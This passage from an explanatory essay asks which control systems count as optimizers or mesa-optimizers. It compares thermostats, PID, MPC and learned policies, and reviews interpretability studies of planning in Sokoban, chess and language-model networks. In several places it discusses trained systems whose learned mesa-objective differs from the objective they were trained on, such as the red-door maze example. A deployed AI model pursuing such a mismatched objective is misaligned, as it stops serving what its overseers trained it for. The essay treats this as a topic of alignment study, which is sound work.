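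A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that was found by another optimizer, called the base optimizer. The base optimizer is usually gradient descent, which searches possible network weights for those that do well on a base objective such as reward. The mesa-objective is the objective that the resulting network uses in its own search. No programmer writes it, and it can differ from the base objective, as it would if training rewarded the room's temperature but the network's search targeted the radiator's.

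An MPC program that engineers wrote by hand is an optimizer because it searches through plans, but it is not a mesa-optimizer because no base optimizer found it.

### When training would favor a search

Many tasks need no internal search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and Q-learning in the example room produced an ordinary thermostat rule. Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to explain when a search would be worth having. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on producing a network that can apply x bits of its own to each new situation, and divides the rest among N situations that all require different policies. Each situation then receives

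(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has P = 100 bits of optimization to use, and giving the network x bits of its own search takes f(x) = x² of them. The rest are divided evenly among the situations the network must handle. With one situation, the best x is only 0.5. With ten situations, training without internal search gives each one 10 bits, while x = 5 gives each one 7.5 bits from training and 5 from search, or 12.5 in total. From 20 situations onward, it is best to use all 100 bits to build the network's search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions, but it helps explain why successful chess programs search during the game while a thermostat does not need to. One rule covers every temperature in the room, so different temperatures do not count as separate situations.

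Pressure for short programs favors search, while pressure for fast programs favors stored answers, which take less time to read than to search for. For example, a program that finds a path through any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, but reading the list is faster.

### Verdicts on the controllers

| Controller | Alternatives it compares while running | Optimizer? | Mesa-optimizer? |
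|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | None | No | No |
| PID | None | No | No |
| Adaptive, with the MIT rule | None, but it follows a slope | Debatable | No |
| Self-tuning regulator | None, but it solves equations | Only if solving equations is search | No |
| Online MPC | Plans | Yes | No, if engineers wrote all of it |
| Explicit MPC | None | No | No |
| Q-learning controller after training | Stored scores of actions | Debatable | Debatable |
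| MPC with costs tuned by Q-learning | Plans | Yes | Debatable |
| Trained policy network | Depends on what training produced | Depends | Depends |

On-off and PID controllers are not optimizers under this definition. Both compare a reading with a setpoint, but they compute only one output and don't compare it with alternatives. If an engineer searched for the best PID gains, the controller is a product of optimization that does no search of its own, like a bottle cap designed to keep water in a bottle.

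Whether the self-tuning regulator is an optimizer under this definition depends on whether a formula that gives the minimum directly counts as search, a question that also came up for MPC.

### The MIT rule

The MIT rule adjusts the gains of a control law to reduce the squared error. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them with respect to an objective. The MIT rule seems to do the same. Each pair of gains is a different policy, and the rule uses gradient descent to look for a better pair.

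However, the rule never computes e²/2, the quantity it reduces. The program multiplies the error by another signal and by γ, then changes the gain by the result. The expression e²/2 appears only in the engineer's derivation, so it is hard to say that the program represents it explicitly. The program also never compares two pairs of gains.

It would be awkward to count the MIT rule as an optimizer because, as noted earlier, it gives the ordinary integral term when it adjusts the reset of a proportional controller. If following the slope of an unstated objective is enough, then every PI loop in a refinery is searching through policies.

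A stricter reading would require the program to contain the objective's formula. Software that trains neural networks usually meets this requirement because it derives the slope from a loss formula in the code, but the MIT rule does not, because an engineer worked out the slope on paper. This reading fits the definition's wording better, but it makes the classification depend on whether the program or an engineer derived the slope.

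### Stored scores and stored answers

After training, the room's Q-learning controller looks up the scores of its two actions and picks the action with the higher score. Between 19 and 20 °C, "on" scores 10 and "off" scores 9. The controller fits a literal reading of the definition because it compares explicit scores for possible outputs and chooses the best. The definition does not mention a plant model, so the controller can qualify without one.

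But this search is very small, because it only compares two scores that training has already computed. If the lower score were deleted from each row, the controller would heat the room in exactly the same way. The scores also apply only to the reward used in training, so a new target would require new scores. Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer. A Q table is similar but not quite the same, because it stores scores instead of outputs.

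TreeQN is a clearer case of an optimizer. Its neural network estimates Q values by running a tree search over predicted future states. Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimizer by design because its developers built in the search.

Explicit MPC may also look through a list, but it looks for the region that contains the current temperature, not for the heater setting with the lowest cost, so it doesn't meet the definition. The engineer's solver searched for those settings beforehand, and the table stores the results. But a bottle cap's shape also comes from its designer's search, and the cap isn't an optimizer.

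The planner whose cost function Q-learning tuned seems to meet both conditions for a mesa-optimizer, because it searches and a base optimizer found some of its parameters. But engineers wrote the search, and training could not have produced a controller without one. Hubinger and colleagues are inconsistent about such systems. They recommend built-in search to reduce the need for mesa-optimization, but they also describe training the "mesa-objective" of a system with built-in search.

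### Identical outputs, different verdicts

The main objection to the definition concerns the planner and the table that replaces it:

1. At every temperature the table covers, it gives the same heater setting as the planner.
2. The planner is an optimizer under the definition, and the table is not.
3. A controller affects the room only through its outputs.
4. The definition therefore separates two controllers that have the same effect on the room.

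This is a serious problem if we call something an optimizer in order to predict what it will do or whether it could do harm. The second premise follows from the definition, and the third is true apart from minor exceptions such as the computer's electricity use.

The usual reply is that the first premise holds only while the problem stays the same. When the household raised the target from 20 to 22 °C, the planner's first setting rose from 0.18 to 1, while the table still gave 0.18. Someone who knew how each controller worked could have predicted this. Hubinger and colleagues also use internal structure to predict behavior. They expect a mesa-optimizer's actions in unfamiliar conditions to serve its mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective, because it computes those actions from the mesa-objective.

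Internal search matters most when the objective is wrong. In the paper's example, training rewards a program for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The program might learn to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a program that searches for routes to red things will find them efficiently. A program that had only memorized the turns in the training mazes would probably run into a wall.

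But the reply works better for changes of goal than for changes of circumstance. A PI controller does no search and does not measure the outdoor temperature, yet it brings the room back to 20 °C after the weather turns colder. A planner does search, but if its model is outdated, it computes the best plan for the house as it used to be. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

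### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 definition, which Demski thinks covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In selection, a program can try any option, score it and try another, and only its final choice matters. In control, a device gets one path through the world, and every action affects which options remain. A heat-seeking missile is Demski's main example of control.

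A planner is doing selection when it simulates "on, on, on", because the simulation leaves the room unchanged and the planner can go on to try the other seven sequences. A thermostat that turns the heater on changes the room and can't go back to compare. Q-learning can count as selection or not, depending on where it runs its trials. In a simulator, a bad trial uses only computing time, but in an occupied house each trial also affects the people living there.

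The two kinds of optimization are also hard to measure on the same scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits among the possibilities. Picking one of eight sequences narrows them down by three bits. For the thermostat, the number of bits depends on what we choose to assume would have happened without it. The thermostat keeps every reading between 19.2 and 20.8 °C. If coin flips decided when the heater ran, about 18% of readings would fall in that range, so the thermostat scores about 2.5 bits. If the heater stayed off instead, the room would settle at 5 °C and no reading would fall in the range, so the score would be infinite.

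Demski goes through a series of examples to ask when a control process becomes an agent:

- Bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or actuators.
- Thermostats measure something and correct it.
- Plants resemble very complex thermostats. They achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, although nothing in them seems to represent a target.
- Guided missiles can use a simple model of the world to track a target, but they probably steer by formulas, without search. (Demski is not sure about real missiles.)
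- Chess programs have to make every move count, so they are control processes, but they choose each move by searching.

Only the chess programs are optimizers under the 2019 definition. Hubinger and colleagues do not count plants as optimizers, because plants follow rules that evolution selected. Demski thinks things become "agent-like" somewhere before chess programs, but does not say exactly where.

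MPC belongs with the chess programs, since it performs selection inside a control process. A trained policy is a control process produced by a selection process, unless it also searches internally. Demski ends by suggesting selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. An engineer can analyze MPC as selection by asking how well the planner picks among simulated plans, or as control by asking how warm the house actually gets.

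### Search in the map or in the territory

John Wentworth suspects that the important difference is whether a search runs on the world or on a model of it, which he calls the territory and the map. Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) gives the example of searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. One method searches the territory by comparing the rocks on a balance, discarding those that are too heavy and keeping the best so far. Another searches the map by weighing every rock, entering the weights in a spreadsheet and running the same algorithm there.

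A map takes work to make, but people can make it before they know its uses. They can also use the spreadsheet to find the lightest rock, or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Searching the territory requires fewer assumptions. The balance method works even if nobody knows any rock's weight in grams, just as many feedback controllers work well when the engineer's model is slightly wrong.

MPC searches in the map, which is its model of the plant, and it can reuse that model when the target or the price changes. The model covers only what its designers included, so one that predicts only temperature will not help if the household starts to care about humidity. Wentworth classifies thermostats as searching in the territory, and notes that an optimal controller may minimize an objective under some model without representing the model or searching it. Explicit MPC and most trained policies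 fit that description while they run. Engineers may still have used either kind of search to design or train them, since a policy can be trained on a real machine (the territory) or in a simulator (the map).

The MIT rule is easier to classify here than under the 2019 definition. It tries gains on the real plant and adjusts them based on the results, which is a search in the territory.

The distinction between testing a change in the planner's model and testing it in the house is useful to an engineer, because the first takes almost no time or gas, while the second takes ten minutes and some gas. One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that the distinction is real, correctly pointing out that a spreadsheet is a physical object too and that the same information exists in either case.

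### Direct and amortised optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* classifies systems by when they do the optimization. A direct optimizer computes an answer for each situation as it arises, while an amortised optimizer learns a function from situations to answers beforehand and then only has to evaluate it. The name "amortised" comes from spreading a large initial computation over many later uses.

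The chemical reactor controller described earlier shows how this can pay off. Its network learned from 6.4 million MPC solutions. At the MPC's average of 20.7 milliseconds each, computing them would take about 37 hours. The network then saves 20 milliseconds per decision, so it recovers that computing time after about 6.6 million decisions. (Training the network takes additional time.)

Millidge lists MPC as direct, and Q-learning and policy gradients as amortised. A Q table therefore counts as amortised, because picking the higher of two stored scores is trivial compared with learning them. Explicit MPC is also amortised in spirit, although its table is calculated exactly rather than learned. Many systems combine direct and amortised optimization. AlphaGo uses learned estimates to guide its tree search, much as a learned terminal cost lets MPC plan over a shorter horizon. People also combine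 the two, acting out of habit in familiar situations and planning in new ones.

Millidge expects direct and amortised optimizers to behave differently in new situations. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can produce behavior unlike anything it has done before. An amortised optimizer depends on how well its learned function generalizes, so it should mostly stay close to what it did in training. In these terms, the worry about mesa-optimizers is that amortised training will create a direct optimizer inside the network. Millidge thinks this would be difficult in networks that compute each output in a fixed number of steps, but that a search might form over several passes if earlier outputs carry information to later ones.

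Recent models make that second possibility more important. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that some AI models now keep improving when they get far more computation per task than they used in training. A function that only reproduced stored answers would gain little from extra computation. The improvement weakens the expectation that a trained network's abilities will stay close to those it had in training, though it does not show that the models search in the 2019 sense.

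### A graded list of traits

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) calls the 2019 definition a promising start but raises two problems. It is unclear what "explicitly represented" means for a human brain, and the definition puts gradient descent, which only makes local improvements, in the same category as a person who plans. Ngo replaces the yes-or-no question with six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. A calculator probably has none of them, and a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers around traffic.

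Applied to the example thermostat and to the MPC from the Indiana house, the list gives roughly these results:

| Trait | Thermostat | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | None | Very slight; its model includes the heat pump's effect on the house |
| Planning: considering many possible sequences of behavior, including long ones | None | Considerable, but only for heating |
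| Consequentialism: choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | None | High |
| Scale: sensitivity to distant and long-term effects | None | One house, one day |
| Coherence: acting as a whole on the plan it judges best | Nothing to conflict, but no plan either | High |
| Flexibility: adapting plans as circumstances change | None, though it reacts to each reading | Moderate; it replans, but only within its model |

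A learned policy that amounts to a thermostat rule gets the same ratings as the thermostat, however long its training took. The list handles doubtful cases better than a single test, because a Q table can rank slightly above a thermostat without being called an optimizer. But Ngo gives no weights or thresholds, so two people could agree on every rating and still disagree about whether MPC is an agent. Ngo describes the list as a starting point and does not claim it is complete.

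Later work has moved further from using search as the test. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with definitions of goal-directedness based on both internal mechanisms and behavior, and recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations.

Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) suggests thinking of a goal as a model of how the world should be, instead of a function that scores every possible world. An architect may have a detailed idea of the ideal cathedral without being able to score two flawed ones. A rocket locked on a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. Control engineers already use something similar in adaptive controllers, where a reference model describes how the plant should respond. The controller reduces the difference between that response and the actual one without ranking the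 other ways the plant could behave.

Ngo also reconsiders how selection and control fit together. Selection can set the goals for control, as when a musician chooses a piece and then practices it, or when MPC in a refinery chooses the setpoints that PID loops hold. But the musician also needs criteria for choosing, and Ngo suggests that people choose goals that preserve their idea of who they are, which would make the outermost loop a control process. One commenter replied that choosing a career is already control in Demski's sense, because a person can pursue only one. Ngo calls the idea of goal-models "fairly inchoate", partly because it relies on the idea of a world-model, which Ngo cannot yet define either.

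## Evidence of search and planning in trained networks

Once trained, a policy network is a fixed function from measurements to actions, just as a PID law is. But the network may compute thousands of intermediate numbers along the way, and some of these could represent candidate plans and their scores. The network would then be doing something like MPC, and it could count as an optimizer under the definition that requires internal search. Researchers have looked for such plans inside networks that solve puzzles or play chess, and more recently inside language models.

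### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play the game with a model-free method. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. It rivalled programs with built-in planners, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues concluded that the network was planning, but their only evidence was its behavior, which a good set of rules of thumb might also produce.

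Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of this kind with probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, a probe used the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square to predict in which direction, if any, the network would next push a box off it. Other probes predicted from which direction the player would next step onto the square. Both kinds did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had apparently already computed these moves. Across the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

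A probe can also find information that the network never uses, or detect a different property from the one intended. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives the example of a probe for king safety in a chess network, which might instead be responding to the number of pieces on the board.

Bush and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the plans changed the moves. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then added numbers to the network's internal state to mark the short route as unused and point to the first step of the long one. When they changed the player's route this way in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. When they changed a box's route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

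When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, giving the network extra time to compute, the routes inside the network became more accurate with each pass through the layers. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the probes could first read its plans.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Having the network wait six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the network solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it.

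The network had also learned to take extra time to plan. Early in a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced the score by 0.1 points. The plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and making the network wait for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. This suggests that the network was not just looking up stored moves.

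### Whether the Sokoban network searches

A network can have a plan without comparing it with others. The 2024 study defined search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. It found no internal number that gave the value of a plan. The waiting time the network needed on a level also did not match the amount of work the level took A*, a standard search algorithm. The study concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search and might instead be refining its plan with heuristics.

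A year later, some of the same researchers reached a different conclusion by studying the network's weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network builds a route. For each direction, the network keeps several grids of numbers the size of the board. A high number on a square means that a box there will move in that grid's direction. Fixed weights extend the routes a little at a time from both ends. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes lead away from the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" grids in one level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

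Erasing the network's memory of the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6% when done in the 59 grids that store routes, and by 10.5% when done in the other 37.

This is good evidence for two of the features at issue. The weights encode where each move takes a box, so the network contains part of a plant model even though its training was model-free. The researchers could also change this part and predict the result. By multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4, they got a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. Routes also suppress one another, which is a comparison between candidates, although the candidates are pieces of plans and some weights favor one direction over another.

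The evidence for a represented objective is weaker. The numbers on a route act somewhat like scores, but they don't include the cost of 0.1 points per step. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They call the network a mesa-optimizer whose learned values differ harmlessly from its reward. That reasonably describes its behavior, but its preference for short routes comes from timing, so it does not explicitly represent that part of its objective. The MIT rule raised a similar difficulty.

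The result held for four other networks of the same design. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without recurrent layers and in one trained to play a simplified version of Pac-Man. But they say it is still unknown whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in chess

The Sokoban network can repeat the same computation many times before it acts. A transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, sends its input through a fixed stack of layers once per output, which limits the length of any internal search. NicholasKees and janus point out that a transformer would also have to learn any repeated subroutine separately in each layer that uses it.

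A transformer trained by Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024) nevertheless came close to grandmaster strength at chess with no search program around it. It learned from the position evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The result shows that strong play doesn't require external search, but not whether the network itself contains a model, compares plans or has an objective.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the tree search that the full engine adds. The network picks a move in one pass through 15 layers. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move.

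The researchers used activation patching: they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the internal numbers for one square from the second run into the first. When they patched the square where the follow-up move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's square and the altered square, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. A probe also predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

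The network therefore represents at least one future move and uses it to choose its current move, which requires some knowledge of how pieces move. But these experiments examined only the best line of play, so they could not show whether the network compares that line with others.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 positions with two lines of play that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, which is some evidence that the network compares lines. Cruz also found weak traces of the seventh move in a line, but could not rule out that the network was matching sophisticated patterns instead of planning.

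A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the same network would choose without its later layers. In 8,648 puzzles, almost half of which ended in checkmate, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the network's final output was different. The look-ahead was working normally, and the network's own estimate of its winning chances favored the correct move in 97% of cases. But the last layers shifted toward safer play, and many of the correct moves were sacrifices. When the researchers changed the network's internal numbers so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

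This result weakens the argument that finding an internal search lets people predict what a system will do. MPC always acts on the best plan it finds, but in a trained network another part may determine the final action.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can also learn to do gradient descent internally. Suppose a transformer receives a few pairs of heater power x and temperature rise y, and has to predict the rise for a new power. One way is to fit a line y = wx. If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on half the summed squared error gives

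w = η × (sum of all x × y)

where η is the step size. With the pairs (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 3), the sum is 3.75, so a step size of 0.8 gives w = 3, which is the heater's true strength. The prediction for a new power x′ is then

η × (sum of all y × (x × x′))

An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can compute a sum of this form. It weights each stored y by how well its x matches the new input. The simplest kind of attention measures this match by multiplying x by the new input. The network can therefore estimate the heater's strength from the examples without changing its trained weights, much as a self-tuning regulator estimates it from readings.

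Such a network fits a model while it runs, but it doesn't compare actions. The squared error appears in the derivation but not in the computation, as with the MIT rule. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues accept that this may be mesa-optimization of a regression error, but don't consider it agentic.

### Language models

The evidence from language models is more limited so far. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked models to finish rhyming couplets, where a first line ending in "fright" might be followed by a second ending in "night". In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the final word of the second line before the model had written any of that line. Ma and Rui then replaced the internal numbers at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost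 no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models kept referring back to the last word of the first line. The probe alone would have suggested that all three models used a plan at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B did.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. A model about to write "accountant" could already represent that word when it chose "an" over "a". This ability grew with model size, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. In both studies the "plan" is a single word, and neither shows that a model scored several candidates.

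Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a marked square. Probes of the model's activations recovered several planned moves and a rough map that included the goal's location. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the activations contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

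The goal's location is the closest thing to a represented objective in these language-model studies, but it did not fully explain the model's behavior. In a maze with a useless key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves toward the key. The decoded map also fails the earlier test for a plant model, because it describes the current maze but not what a move would do. Decoding the plans with probes does not show that the model compared them with alternatives.

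*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a probe could estimate how firmly an agent had settled on an action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But replacing the internal numbers the probe read with those from a case where the agent preferred a different action did not reliably change what the agent did. The numbers may still matter in some way that these interventions missed.

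All of these experiments used models much less capable than the best of 2026, and they concern only plans hidden inside the network. A model that reasons in text can also write down several plans and compare them, and people can read that comparison without a probe.

### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They do this without looking inside the agent at all. The theorem assumes that

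- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other
- the probabilities of each action's effects never change
- the agent sees the full state and follows a fixed policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs
- for every goal made of up to n subgoals, including choices between two such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance

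The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a heater lights on 80% of attempts, and we want to recover that number from an agent that controls it. The agent succeeds if it presses button A and the heater then lights at most k times in ten attempts, or if it presses button B and the heater then lights more than k times. A good agent picks the button more likely to succeed. When k is 7, the heater has a 68% chance of lighting more than seven times, so the agent presses B. When k is 8, the chance of more than eight is only 38%, so it presses A. We can infer from this switch that the heater lights about eight times in ten.

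In general, if the true probability of an outcome is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.8, the error is at most 0.057 for a perfect agent with goals of up to 101 subgoals. The same bound holds for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate if its goals have up to 1,001 subgoals. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

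Richens and colleagues tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

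The theorem supports only the first of the three features. Here "model" means probabilities that predict the effects of actions, which is much more than Conant and Ashby required of a good regulator. But the agent need not use the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without comparing options. The table would also fail the earlier test for an explicit plant model, even though people could work out the heater's reliability from it. The theorem does not cover learned objectives, because the goals come from outside the agent.

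A thermostat falls outside the theorem because it accepts only one kind of goal, a setpoint. It cannot act on an instruction such as "reach 18 °C, then 22 °C, then 18 °C again" unless someone keeps turning the dial. For most of the goals in the theorem, δ would be 1, so the formula would divide by zero and give no bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals for the next step without its policy containing any information about the environment's probabilities. In the example room, the rule "on below 20 °C, otherwise off" also works with a somewhat stronger heater, so nobody could recover the heater's strength of 3 from that rule.

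## Agency as adapting when the effects of actions change

The theorem about general agents assumes that the effects of actions never change. By contrast, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that something is an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in what its actions do.

A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly reduces the flow as well as any device built for the job, but it is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

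### The mouse and the cheese

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3.

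Ordinary variables record what happens in one run: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how that ordinary variable depends on the others. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule for its choice, p for its position, and q for whether it gets the cheese.

Moving the cheese in a single run changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to respond. Changing a mechanism affects every run, so the mouse can learn. If q drops to 0.1 in every run, going left succeeds with probability 0.7, and a mouse that has learned this goes left. It also goes left if q stays at 0.9 and p drops to 0.25, because it will usually slip to the right.

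Two more experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it has no reason to respond to a change in p, so its position matters only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it has no reason to respond to either p or q. Kenton and colleagues' procedure uses such responses to label the choice as a decision and the cheese as the utility that the decision serves. If no mechanism responds in this way, the procedure finds no agent.

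"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a heater altered to cool the room. An existing thermostat would not adapt to the change, so it is not an agent under the paper's definition. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the frozen policy generally is not.

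### Swapping the wires

The altered heater makes a good test for the whole series. Replace the room's heater with a heat pump that can also cool, so that u runs from −1 (full cooling) to 1 (full heating). Then swap two wires, so that every setting has the opposite effect. The 3 in the room's equation becomes −3:

next temperature = 0.9 × current temperature + 0.5 − 3u

Suppose someone swaps the wires when the room is at 19 °C. It is still 5 °C outside, so a constant u = 1 now takes the room to 5 − 30 = −25 °C.

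The on-off controller calls for full heating, and ten minutes later the room is at 14.6 °C. It keeps calling for full heating, and the room approaches −25 °C. The PI controller, whose integral term was 0.5 before the swap, starts lower, at u = 0.75, but the error grows and the power reaches its limit at the next reading. A derivative term would only call for more heating as the room cooled.

A model predictive controller with a fixed model does no better. If it plans one step ahead and minimizes the squared deviation from the target, it chooses u = 0.8, which its model predicts will bring the room to exactly 20 °C, but the room falls to 15.2 °C. It then chooses full heating and predicts 17.2 °C, but the room falls to 11.2 °C. A longer horizon would not help, because every simulated plan uses the same wrong heating coefficient of 3. An observer that attributes prediction errors to the weather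 would not help either. After the first step, it would estimate the outside temperature at −43 °C, and the planner would keep heating.

A self-tuning regulator can recover. The one described earlier estimates the heater's strength, starting with an estimate of 3 and a variance P of 4. It also sets u to 0.8, and the room falls to 15.2 °C. The regulator had predicted a temperature 4.8 degrees higher, and this error moves its estimate from 3 to −1.3. It then sets u to −1, which warms the room. The next four readings are 17.2, 19.0, 20.5 and 20.2 °C.

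How fast it recovers depends on P. The estimate is a weighted average of the old value, 3, and the new value, −3. The old value's weight is 1/P, and the new value's weight is the sum of u² since the swap. The estimate changes sign when the new value's weight exceeds the old value's. If P had shrunk to 0.1 before the swap, this would take eleven readings, and the room would be at −11 °C by then. Some safeguards against dividing by a small estimate would prevent recovery. The filter that L1 adaptive control uses instead of division, in the form Åström gives, is stable only while the estimate stays positive.

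### Direct adaptation with an unknown sign

A standard direct scheme fails because the designer built the sign of the heater's effect into the adaptive law. The simplest such scheme controls the plant dx/dt = ax + bu, where x is the deviation from the target. It sets u = −kx and raises the gain k at the rate x². If b is positive, k grows until the loop is stable. If b is negative, a larger k makes x grow faster, which raises k further.

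A. S. Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every such plant without knowing the sign, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts. Nussbaum disproved this in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). The remedy is to replace −k with a function that keeps changing sign:

u = N(k) × x

dk/dt = x²

*Funnel control* (2023) gives N(k) = k² cos k as one suitable function. As k grows, N swings between ever larger positive and negative values. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2025) describes this as a way for the controller to "probe" both directions.

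A short argument shows why it works. Multiplying the plant's equation by x shows that x²/2 changes at a rate of (a + bN(k)) × x², and x² is also the rate at which k changes. Therefore

x²/2 = (its starting value) + ∫ (a + bN(k)) dk

where the integral runs from the starting k to the present one. The left side cannot be negative. But if k could grow forever, the integral would eventually reach values far below zero, whichever sign b has. So k must stop growing, and it can do so only if x goes to zero.

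The probing can cause large swings in the plant's state, and Brogliato (1992) calls the transient behaviour of such schemes "quite violent". In the formula above, for example, if a and b are both 1 and the system starts with x = 1 and k = 0, the deviation peaks at 2.3 and then dies away, leaving k at 2.8. If the sign of b is then reversed, even a tiny disturbance grows to a deviation of 6.1 before k reaches a value at which the feedback pushes hard enough in the right direction.

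| Controller | Searches over action sequences while running? | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| On-off | No | Drives the room towards −25 °C |
| PID | No | Drives the room towards −25 °C |
| Direct adaptive, sign assumed | No | Adjusts its gains the wrong way |
| Direct adaptive, with Nussbaum's function | No | Can recover, after a large error |
| Indirect self-tuner | No | Recovers once its estimate changes sign |
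| MPC with a fixed model | Yes | Drives the room towards −25 °C |
| MPC that re-estimates the heater's strength | Yes | Can recover |
| Learned thermostat rule, training over | No | Drives the room towards −25 °C |
| Q-learning, still training | No | Can recover by trial and error |

MPC with a fixed model is an optimizer under the search-based definition, but it fails the test of adapting when the effects of its actions change. A self-tuning controller passes this test without planning ahead.

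### What "being informed" may include

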